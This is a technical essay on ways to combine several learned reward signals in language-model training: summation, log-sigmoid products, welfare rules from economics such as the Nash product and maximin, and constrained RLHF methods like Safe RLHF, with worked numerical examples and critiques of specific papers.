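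Training treats rewards as VNM utilities regardless, because it maximises their expected value over random responses. A curve applied to a learned reward could therefore correct it, turning a measure of consistency into a measure of how people value risks. Harsanyi's argument would allow this correction. But the curve would have to come from people's answers to questions about assistants whose responses vary, as in Ann's case, and neither the log-sigmoid nor the Inada transformation was derived that way.

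Agents that act over many steps raise a further difficulty, which is the main subject of Pitis's paper. In his example, an agent balances work and play. Play is worth 0.5 per day and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 per day and loses a tenth. Adding the values of whole plans, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, gives 1.0 for always playing, 3.0 for always working, and 3.2 for playing today and working every day after. The next day the agent faces the same choice and postpones work again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the three plans. Pitis proves that if objectives discount the future at different rates, no reward that depends only on the present state and action can combine them consistently, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already done. This problem doesn't arise if all objectives share one discount rate.

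### The chance of meeting every criterion

The remaining argument for adding is that, if the judgements are independent, the log-sigmoid sum equals the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on every criterion. The argument does not depend on lotteries, and it works for two criteria as well as for ten. It also explains why a developer who wants a response with no serious fault may prefer "together" to "apart".

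Wang and colleagues say the task is impossible without an extra assumption, because separate rewards give only the chance of passing each criterion, not the chance of passing them all together. They assume that judgments of any one response are independent, so learning that a judge found the response helpful must not change the chance that the same judge finds it harmless. Across different responses, helpfulness and harmlessness can be related to any degree.

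Whether a response is helpful and whether it is harmless may not be independent. Suppose a user asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the response gives a precise figure. Nine judges in ten assume the user is a nurse and find the response both helpful and harmless. The tenth thinks the user may be suicidal and finds it neither. The response passes each criterion with probability 0.9, and it passes both with probability 0.9, not the 0.81 that independence would imply.

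Without independence, one can still give limits. If a response passes criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $n$ criteria, then

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big)\;\le\; P(\text{good on all})\;\le\;\min_i p_i.$$

The upper limit holds because a response can't pass all the criteria more often than it passes the hardest one. Its overall pass rate reaches this limit if every judge who fails it on another criterion also fails it on the hardest one. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure rates. If no judge fails the response on more than one criterion, two failure rates of 10% mean that 20% of judges object to something, and ten failure rates of 10% mean that all of them do.

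| Criteria | Chance of passing each | Lowest possible chance of passing all | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With two criteria, the assumption that the judgements are independent often makes no difference to the ranking. The candidate that beats each reference 90% of the time has a probability between 0.80 and 0.90 of being good on both criteria. Its rival, which beats one reference 45% of the time and the other 99%, has a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, so the balanced candidate ranks higher however the judgements are related.

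With ten criteria, wrongly assuming independence can reverse which response training should favour. Suppose one response passes each criterion 90% of the time, while another passes nine of them 99% of the time and the last 50% of the time. Assuming independence, their chances of passing all ten are 0.35 and 0.46, so at $\beta=0.2$ training favours the second by almost 4 to 1. But if the ten reward models mostly detect the same fault, the first response may pass everything almost 90% of the time, while the second can do so at most 50% of the time. Training should then favour the first by up to 19 to 1. Near-duplicate rewards therefore distort a sum of log-sigmoid rewards as well as a sum of raw ones.

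Ranking responses by the upper limit is maximin applied to the probabilities. Ranking them by the lower limit, as long as it is above zero, is the same as adding the probabilities, which is what a sum of plain sigmoids does. So the choice between maximin, the log-sigmoid sum and the sum of sigmoids can be a factual question about how much the judges' objections overlap. If the same judges object to everything, the lowest probability is the right score. If objections never coincide, the sum of probabilities is right. The log-sigmoid sum is right in the case between these, where objections coincide only by chance.

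Answering that question takes data that developers often don't have. Wang and colleagues trained on separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with each label covering only one property, and such data can't show how judgements overlap. A developer could check this with a modest sample by asking the same judges about every criterion on the same responses, then comparing the share who approve on all criteria with the product of the shares who approve on each. If the two differ a lot, the developer can train one reward model to predict whether a judge will approve of a response on every criterion. That model directly gives the probability that the log-sigmoid sum was meant to estimate, so there is no need to add rewards. The drawback is that changing the standard for one criterion then requires new labels, whereas with separate rewards it only requires changing a reference.

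## What other social welfare functions would choose

Anyone who rejects one of Harsanyi's premises, or measures welfare by something other than VNM utility, still needs a rule. Economists have studied many that lie between the sum and maximin. They meant these rules for people's welfare, so suppose for now that the scores of A (10, 1), B (7, 3) and C (4, 4) measure how well off Ann and Ben would be, on a common scale with a meaningful zero.

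### A family of rules from the sum to maximin

The isoelastic family ranks outcomes by

$$W_\alpha=\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1),\qquad W_1=\sum_i \log u_i.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality. A small gain for someone with utility $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0$ every point of utility counts the same, which gives the utilitarian rule. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) names Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer as its defenders. At $\alpha=1$ a point counts half as much for someone who is twice as well off, which gives the Nash product. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest utility matters, which gives maximin, the rule that economists associate with John Rawls. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026)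 traces this family of welfare functions to 1970 work by the economist Anthony Atkinson.

These are the logarithms and powers $r^p$ that Cousins's conditions allow, with $p=1-\alpha$. In his textbook, the economist Hervé Moulin derives the family from six axioms. The ranking of outcomes must be separable, not depend on who has which utility, not jump when utilities change slightly, and stay the same if everyone's utility is multiplied by the same factor. An outcome must also rank higher when someone gains and no one loses, and it must not rank lower after a transfer that narrows the gap between two people and leaves their total unchanged.

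We can compare the rules by finding, for each response, the score that would be just as good if Ann and Ben both had it. This score is the average of $u_i^{1-\alpha}$, raised to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$, or the geometric mean of their scores when $\alpha=1$.

| Rule | A (10, 1) | B (7, 3) | C (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (utilitarian) | **5.5** | 5 | 4 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 4.33 | **4.79** | 4 |
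| $\alpha=1$ (Nash product) | 3.16 | **4.58** | 4 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 1.82 | **4.20** | 4 |
| $\alpha=3$ | 1.41 | 3.90 | **4** |
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | **4** |

C is worth 4 under every rule because Ann and Ben have the same score. A loses value fastest because its scores are furthest apart. The earlier thresholds for $p$ correspond to $\alpha$ values of about 0.27 and 2.6, so a person can be quite unsure about $\alpha$ and still be sure of B. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family to judge voting rules. It also includes maximax, which ranks outcomes by the best-off person, picks A, and breaks the axiom about transfers. The paper treats maximax mainly as a model of unfairness.

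According to a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), the rules strictly between the two ends need a fixed zero that everyone shares. Learned rewards therefore need such a zero before any of these rules can apply.

### Rules that give up an axiom

Leximin breaks maximin's ties by comparing the next-lowest utility, but a small change in utilities can abruptly reverse its ranking. It ranks (4, 1000) above (4, 4), but (4.001, 4.001) above (4, 1000). If utilities vary continuously, assigning each outcome a single number can't reproduce this ranking, so a developer can't express leximin as a reward.

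When scores are coarse, a weighted sum can rank outcomes as leximin does. If Ann and Ben each get a whole number from 0 to 10, counting the lower score ten times and the higher score once ranks every pair of scores in the same order as leximin. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) uses weights that fall by a constant factor from the worst-off person upwards and calls the resulting rule leximin, which is accurate only if the weights fall fast enough.

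That formula belongs to the rank-weighted or generalised Gini rules, which John Weymark formalised in 1981. They sort the utilities from lowest to highest and add them with weights that never rise:

$$\sum_i w_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives maximin. If the lower utility counts $k$ times as much as the higher, A, B and C get $10+k$, $7+3k$ and $4+4k$. A wins if $k$ is below 1.5, B wins if it is between 1.5 and 3, and C wins if it is above 3. The extra weight goes to whoever is worse off. Ben never does better than Ann on these three responses, so the totals are the same as if Ben's utility always counted $k$ times. They would differ for a response that gave Ann 3 and Ben 7. With $k=2$, it would get 13, the same as B, while a sum that always counted Ben double would give it 17.

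No sum of transformed scores can reproduce such a rule, even for two people. Suppose that $k=2$ and that adding $f(u)$ for each person gave the same ranking. (Both people need the same function, up to a constant, because the rule treats them alike.) The rule ranks (4, 5) equally with (3, 7), (4, 7) with (3, 9), and (6, 7) with (5, 9). Therefore

$$f(7)-f(5)=f(4)-f(3)=f(9)-f(7)=f(6)-f(5).$$

But then $f(7)=f(6)$, although a higher utility must count for more. A developer who wants this rule has to add a term that depends on several scores at once. For $k=2$ and two people, that means adding the lower score to the ordinary total.

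Serge-Christophe Kolm's family of functions does not satisfy the axiom about multiplying everyone's utility. It ranks outcomes by $-\sum_i e^{-tu_i}$, and the ranking stays the same when everyone's utility rises by the same amount. The smooth minimum is the case $t=1$. The family picks A if $t$ is below about 0.06, C if $t$ is above 0.61, and B in between. These thresholds depend on the unit of utility, so dividing all scores by 10 would multiply the thresholds by 10.

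Aversion to inequality can also depend on how well off everyone is. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which applies its rules to medical triage, considers two axioms for how it may vary. Under the first, a rule that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one must still prefer it when everyone's utility shrinks in the same proportion, so aversion to inequality can only rise as people become better off. Adding up $\log(1+u)$, which switched from B to A when we shrank every score, has this property. Under the second, aversion to inequality can only fall as people become better off, which suits someone who thinks that equality matters most when everyone is doing badly.

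### What each rule will trade

These rules differ more than their choices among the three responses show. The next table compares them on three harder questions. How high must Ann's score be for a response to be as good as B if Ben's score is 1, or if it is 0? How many people must go from 9 to 10 to match raising one person from 1 to 2? And how many points may someone at 10 lose to raise someone else from 1 to 1.1?

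| Rule | Ann's score if Ben has 1 | Ann's score if Ben has 0 | People who must gain | Points taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest score counts double | 11 | 13 | 2 | 0.2 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 11.4 | 19.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Nash product | 21 | No score is enough | 7 | 0.9 |
| $\alpha=2$ | No score is enough | No score is enough | 45 | 4.8 |
| $\alpha=3$ | No score is enough | No score is enough | 320 | 7.7 |
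| Maximin | No score is enough | No score is enough | No number is enough | 8.9 |

When $\alpha$ is below 1, a high enough score for Ann can make up for any score for Ben, however low, so a mild curve only raises the score Ann needs. The same is true of the Nash product ($\alpha=1$), unless Ben's score is exactly zero. When $\alpha$ is above 1, Ann's contribution to the total has an upper limit. With $\alpha=2$, no response that gives Ben less than 2.1 can match response B, however much Ann likes it.

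Utilitarians object to the last two columns. Under maximin, a gain of a tenth of a point for the worst-off person justifies almost any loss to others, however many of them there are. And if nothing can raise Ben above 1, maximin ranks every response that gives him 1 and Ann at least 1 equally, so it can't choose among them. The sum and the Nash product still rank these responses by Ann's score, because Ben's score adds the same amount to each sum and multiplies each product by the same factor. Leximin does too, because it compares Ann's scores when Ben's are tied.

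Harsanyi argued against Rawls that someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is 5.5 for A and 4 for C, and choosing C would mean acting as if one were certain to be the worse-off person. Rawls denied that people choosing principles of justice should rely on such probabilities. He also applied his principle to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income, which are very different from a score for one chatbot answer. His work is therefore weak support for applying maximin to reward scores.

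A utilitarian can object to the Nash product and the other curves on the grounds that utility should already include diminishing returns. If a second slice of bread does Ann less good than the first, her utility rises by less. A further curve then discounts gains that do her just as much good, merely because she is doing well. The Nash product is also very sensitive near its zero. Raising Ben's utility from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, which makes up for halving Ann's from 10 to 5. Defenders can answer that zero is the point at which someone would walk away from an agreement, as in the bargaining theory that gave the rule its name. But what a person could get by walking away reflects bargaining power, and a utilitarian sees no reason for that to determine who gets help.

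Rank-weighted rules avoid this sensitivity, but they change how much a person's gain counts when she overtakes someone else. If Ben has 5, a point for Ann counts double while she is below 5 and single once she passes him. A utilitarian will ask why a gain of the same size should count half as much just because she is now ahead of Ben.

### What people choose when asked

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested some of the intuitions these replies depend on in *Intuitions of Compromise*. Participants in the United States chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The sum favours the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153, and the Nash product favours the equal one.

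When the two rules disagreed and participants had no chart, they gave 116 of 216 answers to the product's choice, 37 to the sum's, and the rest to the third option. With charts, the product's share rose to between 145 and 165 of 216, even when the chart represented the sum as an area. The charts were useful, since without them participants picked the proposal that both rules favoured only 56 times out of 132, barely better than guessing. Participants also preferred the product's choice to maximin's when those two disagreed.

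The results count against treating the sum as the obvious default, but they count less against utilitarianism, because the outcomes were dollars, waiting days, travel minutes and years of life rather than utilities. If the benefit of a saving grew with its logarithm, a utilitarian would add the logarithms of the dollar savings. The phrase "best compromise" may also have steered people towards balanced proposals.

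Layard and Oparina come closer to the question by asking about welfare itself. In August 2025, they asked 2,068 UK adults how much it is worth to help someone move up one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, if the step from 2 to 3 is worth 100. The median answer fell steadily for higher steps, to 80 for the step from 4 to 5 and 49 for the step from 9 to 10. This fits an $\alpha$ of 0.48, which is close to adding square roots. If the scores of A, B and C were life satisfaction, this $\alpha$ would select B.

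The estimate varied with how well people understood the task. Among the 21% who said the questions made no sense at all, $\alpha$ was −0.10, and among the 27% who said they made complete sense, it was 0.61. The survey told people to use their own understanding of each level. Someone who thinks that going from 2 to 3 improves a person's life more than going from 9 to 10 would give such answers and could still be a utilitarian. Layard and Oparina assume that the steps are equal, and support this by noting that when people answer twice, their answers are about equally consistent at every level.

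Asking people to choose between gambles gives a much larger $\alpha$ than asking them directly. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Crispin Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13 based on the gambles, depending on the method of analysis, and more than 50 based on the direct questions. The gambles correspond to an $\alpha$ of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, a range in which the choice changes from B to C. But people's choices between gambles may also reflect caution about risk.

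How often the choice of rule matters may depend on the data. Moore and colleagues calculated that the sum and the Nash product would give different answers in 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values for and against an action, and in about 1% or less of cases in two other existing datasets. They describe these as ballpark figures. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) found no reliable difference in how much people agreed with consensus statements selected using different members of the isoelastic family.

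### Why criteria need a different argument

With personal rewards, there are two moral reasons to depart from the sum. One is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever anyone else has. This view, often called prioritarianism, supports a sum of transformed utilities. The other is an objection to inequality itself. On that view, the value of Ann's gain depends on how Ben is doing, which is a reason for a rank-weighted rule.

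Neither reason applies to helpfulness and harmlessness, which have no interests of their own. Moulin's axiom about transfers also loses its appeal, because moving a point from clarity to harmlessness doesn't make anything more equal in a way that matters. Criteria aren't interchangeable either, so there is no reason to expect one $\alpha$ to suit them all.

The remaining argument is about the quality of the response. A criterion may saturate, so that once an answer is clear enough, more clarity adds little. The developer should then measure how quickly the added benefit falls for that criterion. Other criteria may need a different curve or none. In other cases, a response may be useless unless it meets every criterion, as when an answer about a drug dose needs both the right number and the right unit. That supports multiplying the probabilities of meeting each criterion, if the judgements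 are independent. The product is zero when failure is certain, whereas a learned reward has no natural zero.

Someone who favours addition can reasonably reply to the argument from saturation that if extra clarity is worth little, the clarity reward should rise by little, so the developer should correct the reward before adding it. In practice, this correction is the same as transforming the reward, so the disagreement is only about what to call the reward. The requirement to meet every criterion is a stronger objection to the raw sum, because correcting the score on one criterion for diminishing returns doesn't make it necessary to meet another.

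The number of criteria also matters in ways that have no parallel when combining people's welfare. Counting the same reward twice distorts the Nash product, as it does the sum, but doesn't change how maximin ranks responses. Maximin is more vulnerable to errors, though. Suppose a response deserves the same score on ten criteria and each reward model makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score will be about 1.5 too low on average, and training will focus on raising the score from whichever reward model underrated the response most. A criterion that hardly applies, such as humour in a reply about tax, can also have the lowest score for every response, in which case maximin ignores differences on all the other criteria.

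### GTAlign and the square root of two welfares

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a language model with a Nash product as the reward, $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ is the model's. Their method treats a conversation as a game. The model first writes out payoffs for itself and the user, depending on whether the user's question is clear or vague and whether the model answers, asks for clarification, or does both. It then analyses the payoffs and writes its reply.

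$U$ gives a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.3 to sparing the user a long wait for reasoning, and 0.2 to suitable length. $L$ gives 0.4 to answer quality, 0.2 to length, with a longer target, and 0.4 to using the required format and handling the payoffs well. So the model's "welfare" is a score for quality, length and format. Zhu and colleagues say that the product enforces fairness by ensuring that training ignores neither side, but both scores are criteria for a good reply, so the case for the product depends on whether a good reply must score high on both.

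They derive the formula by requiring that it treat $U$ and $L$ alike, rise when either rises, and be zero when either is zero. The last requirement rules out every $\alpha$ below 1. But the harmonic mean ($\alpha=2$) and every larger $\alpha$ meet all three requirements, as the geometric mean does. To single out the product, they would need a further condition, for instance that changing the unit of $U$ or $L$ separately should not change the ranking.

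The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 150 steps of reinforcement learning and a larger model as judge. The tasks were competition maths, writing, ambiguous questions and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers compared training on the product with training on $U$ alone, $L$ alone and an equally weighted sum. On $\sqrt{UL}$, the product-trained model beat the best alternative on each task by 7.2% on average. This is expected, since the model was trained to maximise that quantity, so the separate scores for $U$ and $L$ are more informative.

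| Task | $U$ after training on sum / product | $L$ after training on sum / product | $U+L$ after training on sum / product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.292 / **0.417** | **0.626** / 0.611 | 0.918 / **1.028** |
| Writing | 0.397 / **0.465** | **0.780** / 0.753 | 1.177 / **1.218** |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 / **0.656** | 0.798 / **0.816** | 1.416 / **1.472** |
| Safety | 0.620 / **0.622** | 0.804 / **0.824** | 1.424 / **1.446** |

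The product-trained model also has the higher total on all four tasks. A model that had fully optimised the sum would have a total at least as high as any other model's, so the sum-trained model was probably not fully optimised. We therefore can't use the experiment to determine which compromise each rule leads to. It may show that $\sqrt{UL}$ is easier to train on. At the sum-trained model's average scores on maths, a small gain in $U$ raises $\sqrt{UL}$ about 2.1 times as much as an equal gain in $L$. A sum that gave $U$ double weight would have had a similar effect, but the researchers didn't include one.

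The paper's prompts make the comparison even less clear. The training prompt tells the model to choose the action with the highest sum of the two payoffs, although the paper says the choice is made by geometric mean. Those payoffs can be negative, and multiplying negative numbers doesn't give a sensible ranking. For harmful requests, the paper says that a plain refusal earns 0.5 and a refusal with a safe alternative earns 1, but the printed prompt for the judge reverses these scores.

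Three people also rated answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.46 for the original model, 3.73 after training on example answers, and 4.15 for GTAlign. The ratings correlated well with $\sqrt{UL}$ (0.77). They are good evidence that the whole method improved the answers, but the raters saw no answers from the sum-trained model, so we can't use their ratings to decide whether to multiply or add.

### Learning the rule from choices

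Zhu and colleagues chose their rule in advance. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* whether one can instead infer a rule from past decisions. Their motivating example is health officials in the pandemic, whose decisions on schools and restaurants helped some people and hurt others.

For example, suppose an official follows some rule in the isoelastic family, counts Ann and Ben equally, and chooses B over A. Then $\alpha$ must be above 0.27. If the official also chooses B over C, $\alpha$ must be below 2.6. Each further choice between suitable options narrows the range. If the official may count some people more than others, the learner must also estimate those weights, and choosing B over A might reflect favour towards Ben instead of aversion to inequality.

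Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only with $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of people, if the weights are known, and with $d\log d$ if they aren't. Going from 10 people to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number needed by about 3 if the weights are known and 300 if they aren't. If a quarter of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the bound on the number of comparisons is about four times as high.

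They tested an algorithm on data from a US nonprofit that distributes donated food, using earlier researchers' models of how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued different allocations. But they simulated the choices between allocations from a rule they had picked themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a known rule from noisy choices, but not whether any real official follows such a rule. Rules with $\alpha$ above 1 were harder to pin down, probably because changing $\alpha$ there alters fewer choices. This is a drawback because in that range a high score stops making up for a very low one.

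Follow-up work by Pardeshi and colleagues (2026) reverses the problem. A decision-maker picks the rule, and an algorithm learns people's utilities while repeatedly handing out something scarce, such as tutoring slots. Under every rule the paper considers, welfare rises with each person's utility, so optimistic estimates of those utilities give an optimistic estimate of welfare. The same method therefore works for isoelastic, Kolm and rank-weighted rules. The method's total shortfall from the best fixed policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

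Both approaches depend on how much each person gains, and the usual preference data may not contain this. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response has a utility of 2 for everybody and another has 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. The sums are equal, but the first response has the higher Nash product. Halpern and colleagues report that, even in simple models, one comparison per annotator isn't enough to determine which of two responses a more egalitarian rule should rank higher. With two comparisons per annotator, and under mild conditions, one can work out what types of people there are and how common each type is, and then optimise any welfare function.

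## Limits and switching rules in place of addition

Every rule so far needs some rate of exchange between rewards. Even maximin requires a scale on which levels of helpfulness and harmlessness can be compared. A developer may not want any such rate for some criteria. For example, a hospital's assistant should not reveal patients' records to strangers, however useful the answer would be. The developer can instead maximise one reward subject to a minimum on another. In the running example, a minimum of 3 on the second reward rules out A (10, 1), and B (7, 3) then beats C (4, 4) on the first reward.

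Unlike adding two rewards, setting a limit on one of them doesn't require them to share a unit. But if a reward is learned only from comparisons, a developer still needs a reference response or safety labels to fix its zero before setting a limit on it.

### How a limit becomes a weight

Let $r$ be the reward to maximise, $g$ the reward with a limit, and $b$ the minimum. The usual formulation puts the limit on the average of $g$ over the policy's responses:

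$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[g]\ge b.$$

The standard way to solve this is due to Lagrange, and has three steps.

1. Move the limit into the objective, with a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ called a Lagrange multiplier:
$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[g]-b\big).$$
Imagine an opponent who picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the last bracket is negative and the opponent can make $L$ as low as they like. If the policy meets the limit, the best they can do is remove the penalty. So the policy that does best against this opponent is the one that solves the original problem.
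2. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy. The term $\lambda b$ is a constant, so this is ordinary training on the reward $r+\lambda g$, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp\big((r+\lambda g)/\beta\big)$.
3. Hold the policy fixed and adjust the weight, with a step size $\eta$:
$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda-\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[g]-b)\big).$$
The weight rises while the average is below the limit and falls once it is above.

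Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely, $\beta=1$, and the second reward must average at least 3. With $\lambda=0$, the policy nearly always gives A and the second reward averages 1.1, so $\lambda$ rises. With $\lambda=4$, the average is 3.7, so $\lambda$ falls. $\lambda$ settles at 2.23, where the policy gives A 14% of the time, B 59% and C 27%.

Training on the raw sum with a weight of 2.23 would have produced exactly the same policy. A limit on the average is therefore a way of choosing the weights in a sum, and using one does not avoid adding the rewards. The difference is that the developer supplies a standard to meet, as with the log-sigmoid's references, instead of an exchange rate between the rewards.

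The final weight means that lowering the minimum by a small amount would raise the objective by 2.23 times that amount. Defenders of addition can argue that if the weight were 500, most developers would relax the limit, which suggests that they had an acceptable rate of trade-off in mind all along. This argument doesn't apply to every limit, because a company that must obey a privacy law can't relax that limit, however much doing so would raise the objective.

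### Constrained RLHF and Safe RLHF

Two papers from October 2023 brought this method to language models, for different reasons. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, 2023) wanted to stop training from pushing rewards beyond the point where they are useful. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the model's reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human judgement.

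When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the quality measure rose and then fell. They called the turning points proxy points and used them as limits. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of limits differed from the two points found separately. The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its proxy point. In this version, the weight on a reward can go negative, so training pushes the reward back down if it overshoots. It beat a fixed weighted sum over five runs, even though the researchers had picked the sum's weights as the best of ten attempts. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower made the results worse, so users have to know fairly precisely where the rewards stop being reliable. Finding those points requires access to the true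 measure of quality, which reward models are meant to replace.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a limit for safety. Annotators at a data firm ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. The researchers fitted a cost model to both the rankings and the labels. The labels fix the zero at even odds that a response is harmful. In the first round of training the average cost had to be at most 0, and in the next two rounds at most −3, which corresponds to a 95% chance that a response is harmless. Their weight update is

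$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-\text{limit}).$$

With $\lambda=1$ and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.04, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises the weight by about 8%.

Training started from Alpaca-7B, an open model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts, most of which were chosen to provoke them. After three rounds, the rate fell to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness. A lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. Most of this improvement can't be credited to the limit, because each round also added new human labels, and the later rounds added prompts that the previous model had failed on.

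The more relevant comparison is with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less reduced harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated them below the adjustable weight. In theory, some fixed weight has the same optimal policy as the adjustable weight, so either none of the seven was close enough to it, or changing the weight during training makes a good policy easier to reach.

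A worked example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) makes it plausible that seven guesses would miss. One of its two responses scores 1 on the main reward and −0.7 on safety, and the other scores 0 and 0.3. Safety must average at least 0, so the policy can give the unsafe response at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the starting model gives it. The right weight on safety is 1, which gives both responses a total of 0.3. But because $\beta$ is 0.05, a weight of 0.9 would raise the share of unsafe responses to 76%, and a weight of 1.1 would cut it to 5%.

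### Getting the final model to meet the limit

The same sensitivity makes the adjustable weight unstable. The weight grows while the limit is broken and is still high when the policy complies, so the policy becomes overcautious. The weight then falls too far and the policy breaks the limit again. In the simplest problems of this kind, the policy and the weight spiral slightly further from the solution with each round of updates. Existing guarantees mostly cover the average of all the models produced during training, which is a serious weakness because developers release the last one. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2023.

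Li and colleagues address this problem by anticipating the next step. Their practical version updates the weight with $2v_t-v_{t-1}$, where $v_t$ is the violation measured at step $t$. A shrinking violation then counts for less, so the weight stops rising earlier. They prove that the final policy and weight approach the solution at a steady rate if every probability can be chosen freely. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update. The proof assumes that at least one policy meets every limit with a margin. If none does, the weight keeps rising, which may be a sign that the limits are incompatible.

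Their experiment used Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The new method met the safety limit with competitive rewards, and the standard updates did worse on safety. But they deliberately made the standard method unstable by using a step size of 0.5 for the weight, whereas Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that the new method tolerates large steps, but not that it improves on a carefully tuned standard run.

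Other recent work addresses different parts of the problem. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for conversations of any length, without first fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including those used only to collect feedback. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates text. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Lagrangian form but keeps its multipliers fixed, and states that it therefore trains on a weighted sum rather than solving a constrained problem.

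### A good average can hide bad cases

Suppose a policy gives 100 responses, of which 95 score +1 for harmlessness and 5 score −10. The average is 0.45, so the policy meets a limit that requires an average of at least 0. It would also meet a limit of 0.4, but a policy whose responses all score +0.3 would not.

| Measure | 95 at +1, 5 at −10 | All at +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.45** | 0.3 |
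| Share below 0 | 5% | **0%** |
| Average of the worst tenth | −4.5 | **0.3** |

Tightening the limit doesn't reliably help. If training raises the 95 good responses from +1 to +2, the average rises to 1.4 even if the five bad ones don't change. As with the raw sum, harmless answers about cooking can make up for harmful answers about poisons.

A limit on the average reward can even make it optimal to give bad responses. Suppose that B scored (7, 2.4), that the second reward must average 2.4, and that the KL penalty is negligible. Always giving B meets the limit, with an average first reward of 7. Giving A 53% of the time and C 47% also meets it, with an average first reward of 7.2. The optimal policy therefore gives A, the worst response for harmlessness, more than half the time.

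Dai and colleagues first wrote down a limit on every response, then replaced it with a limit on the average because they saw no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter limit with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same substitution for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, but bad cases can remain as long as the limit is on the average.

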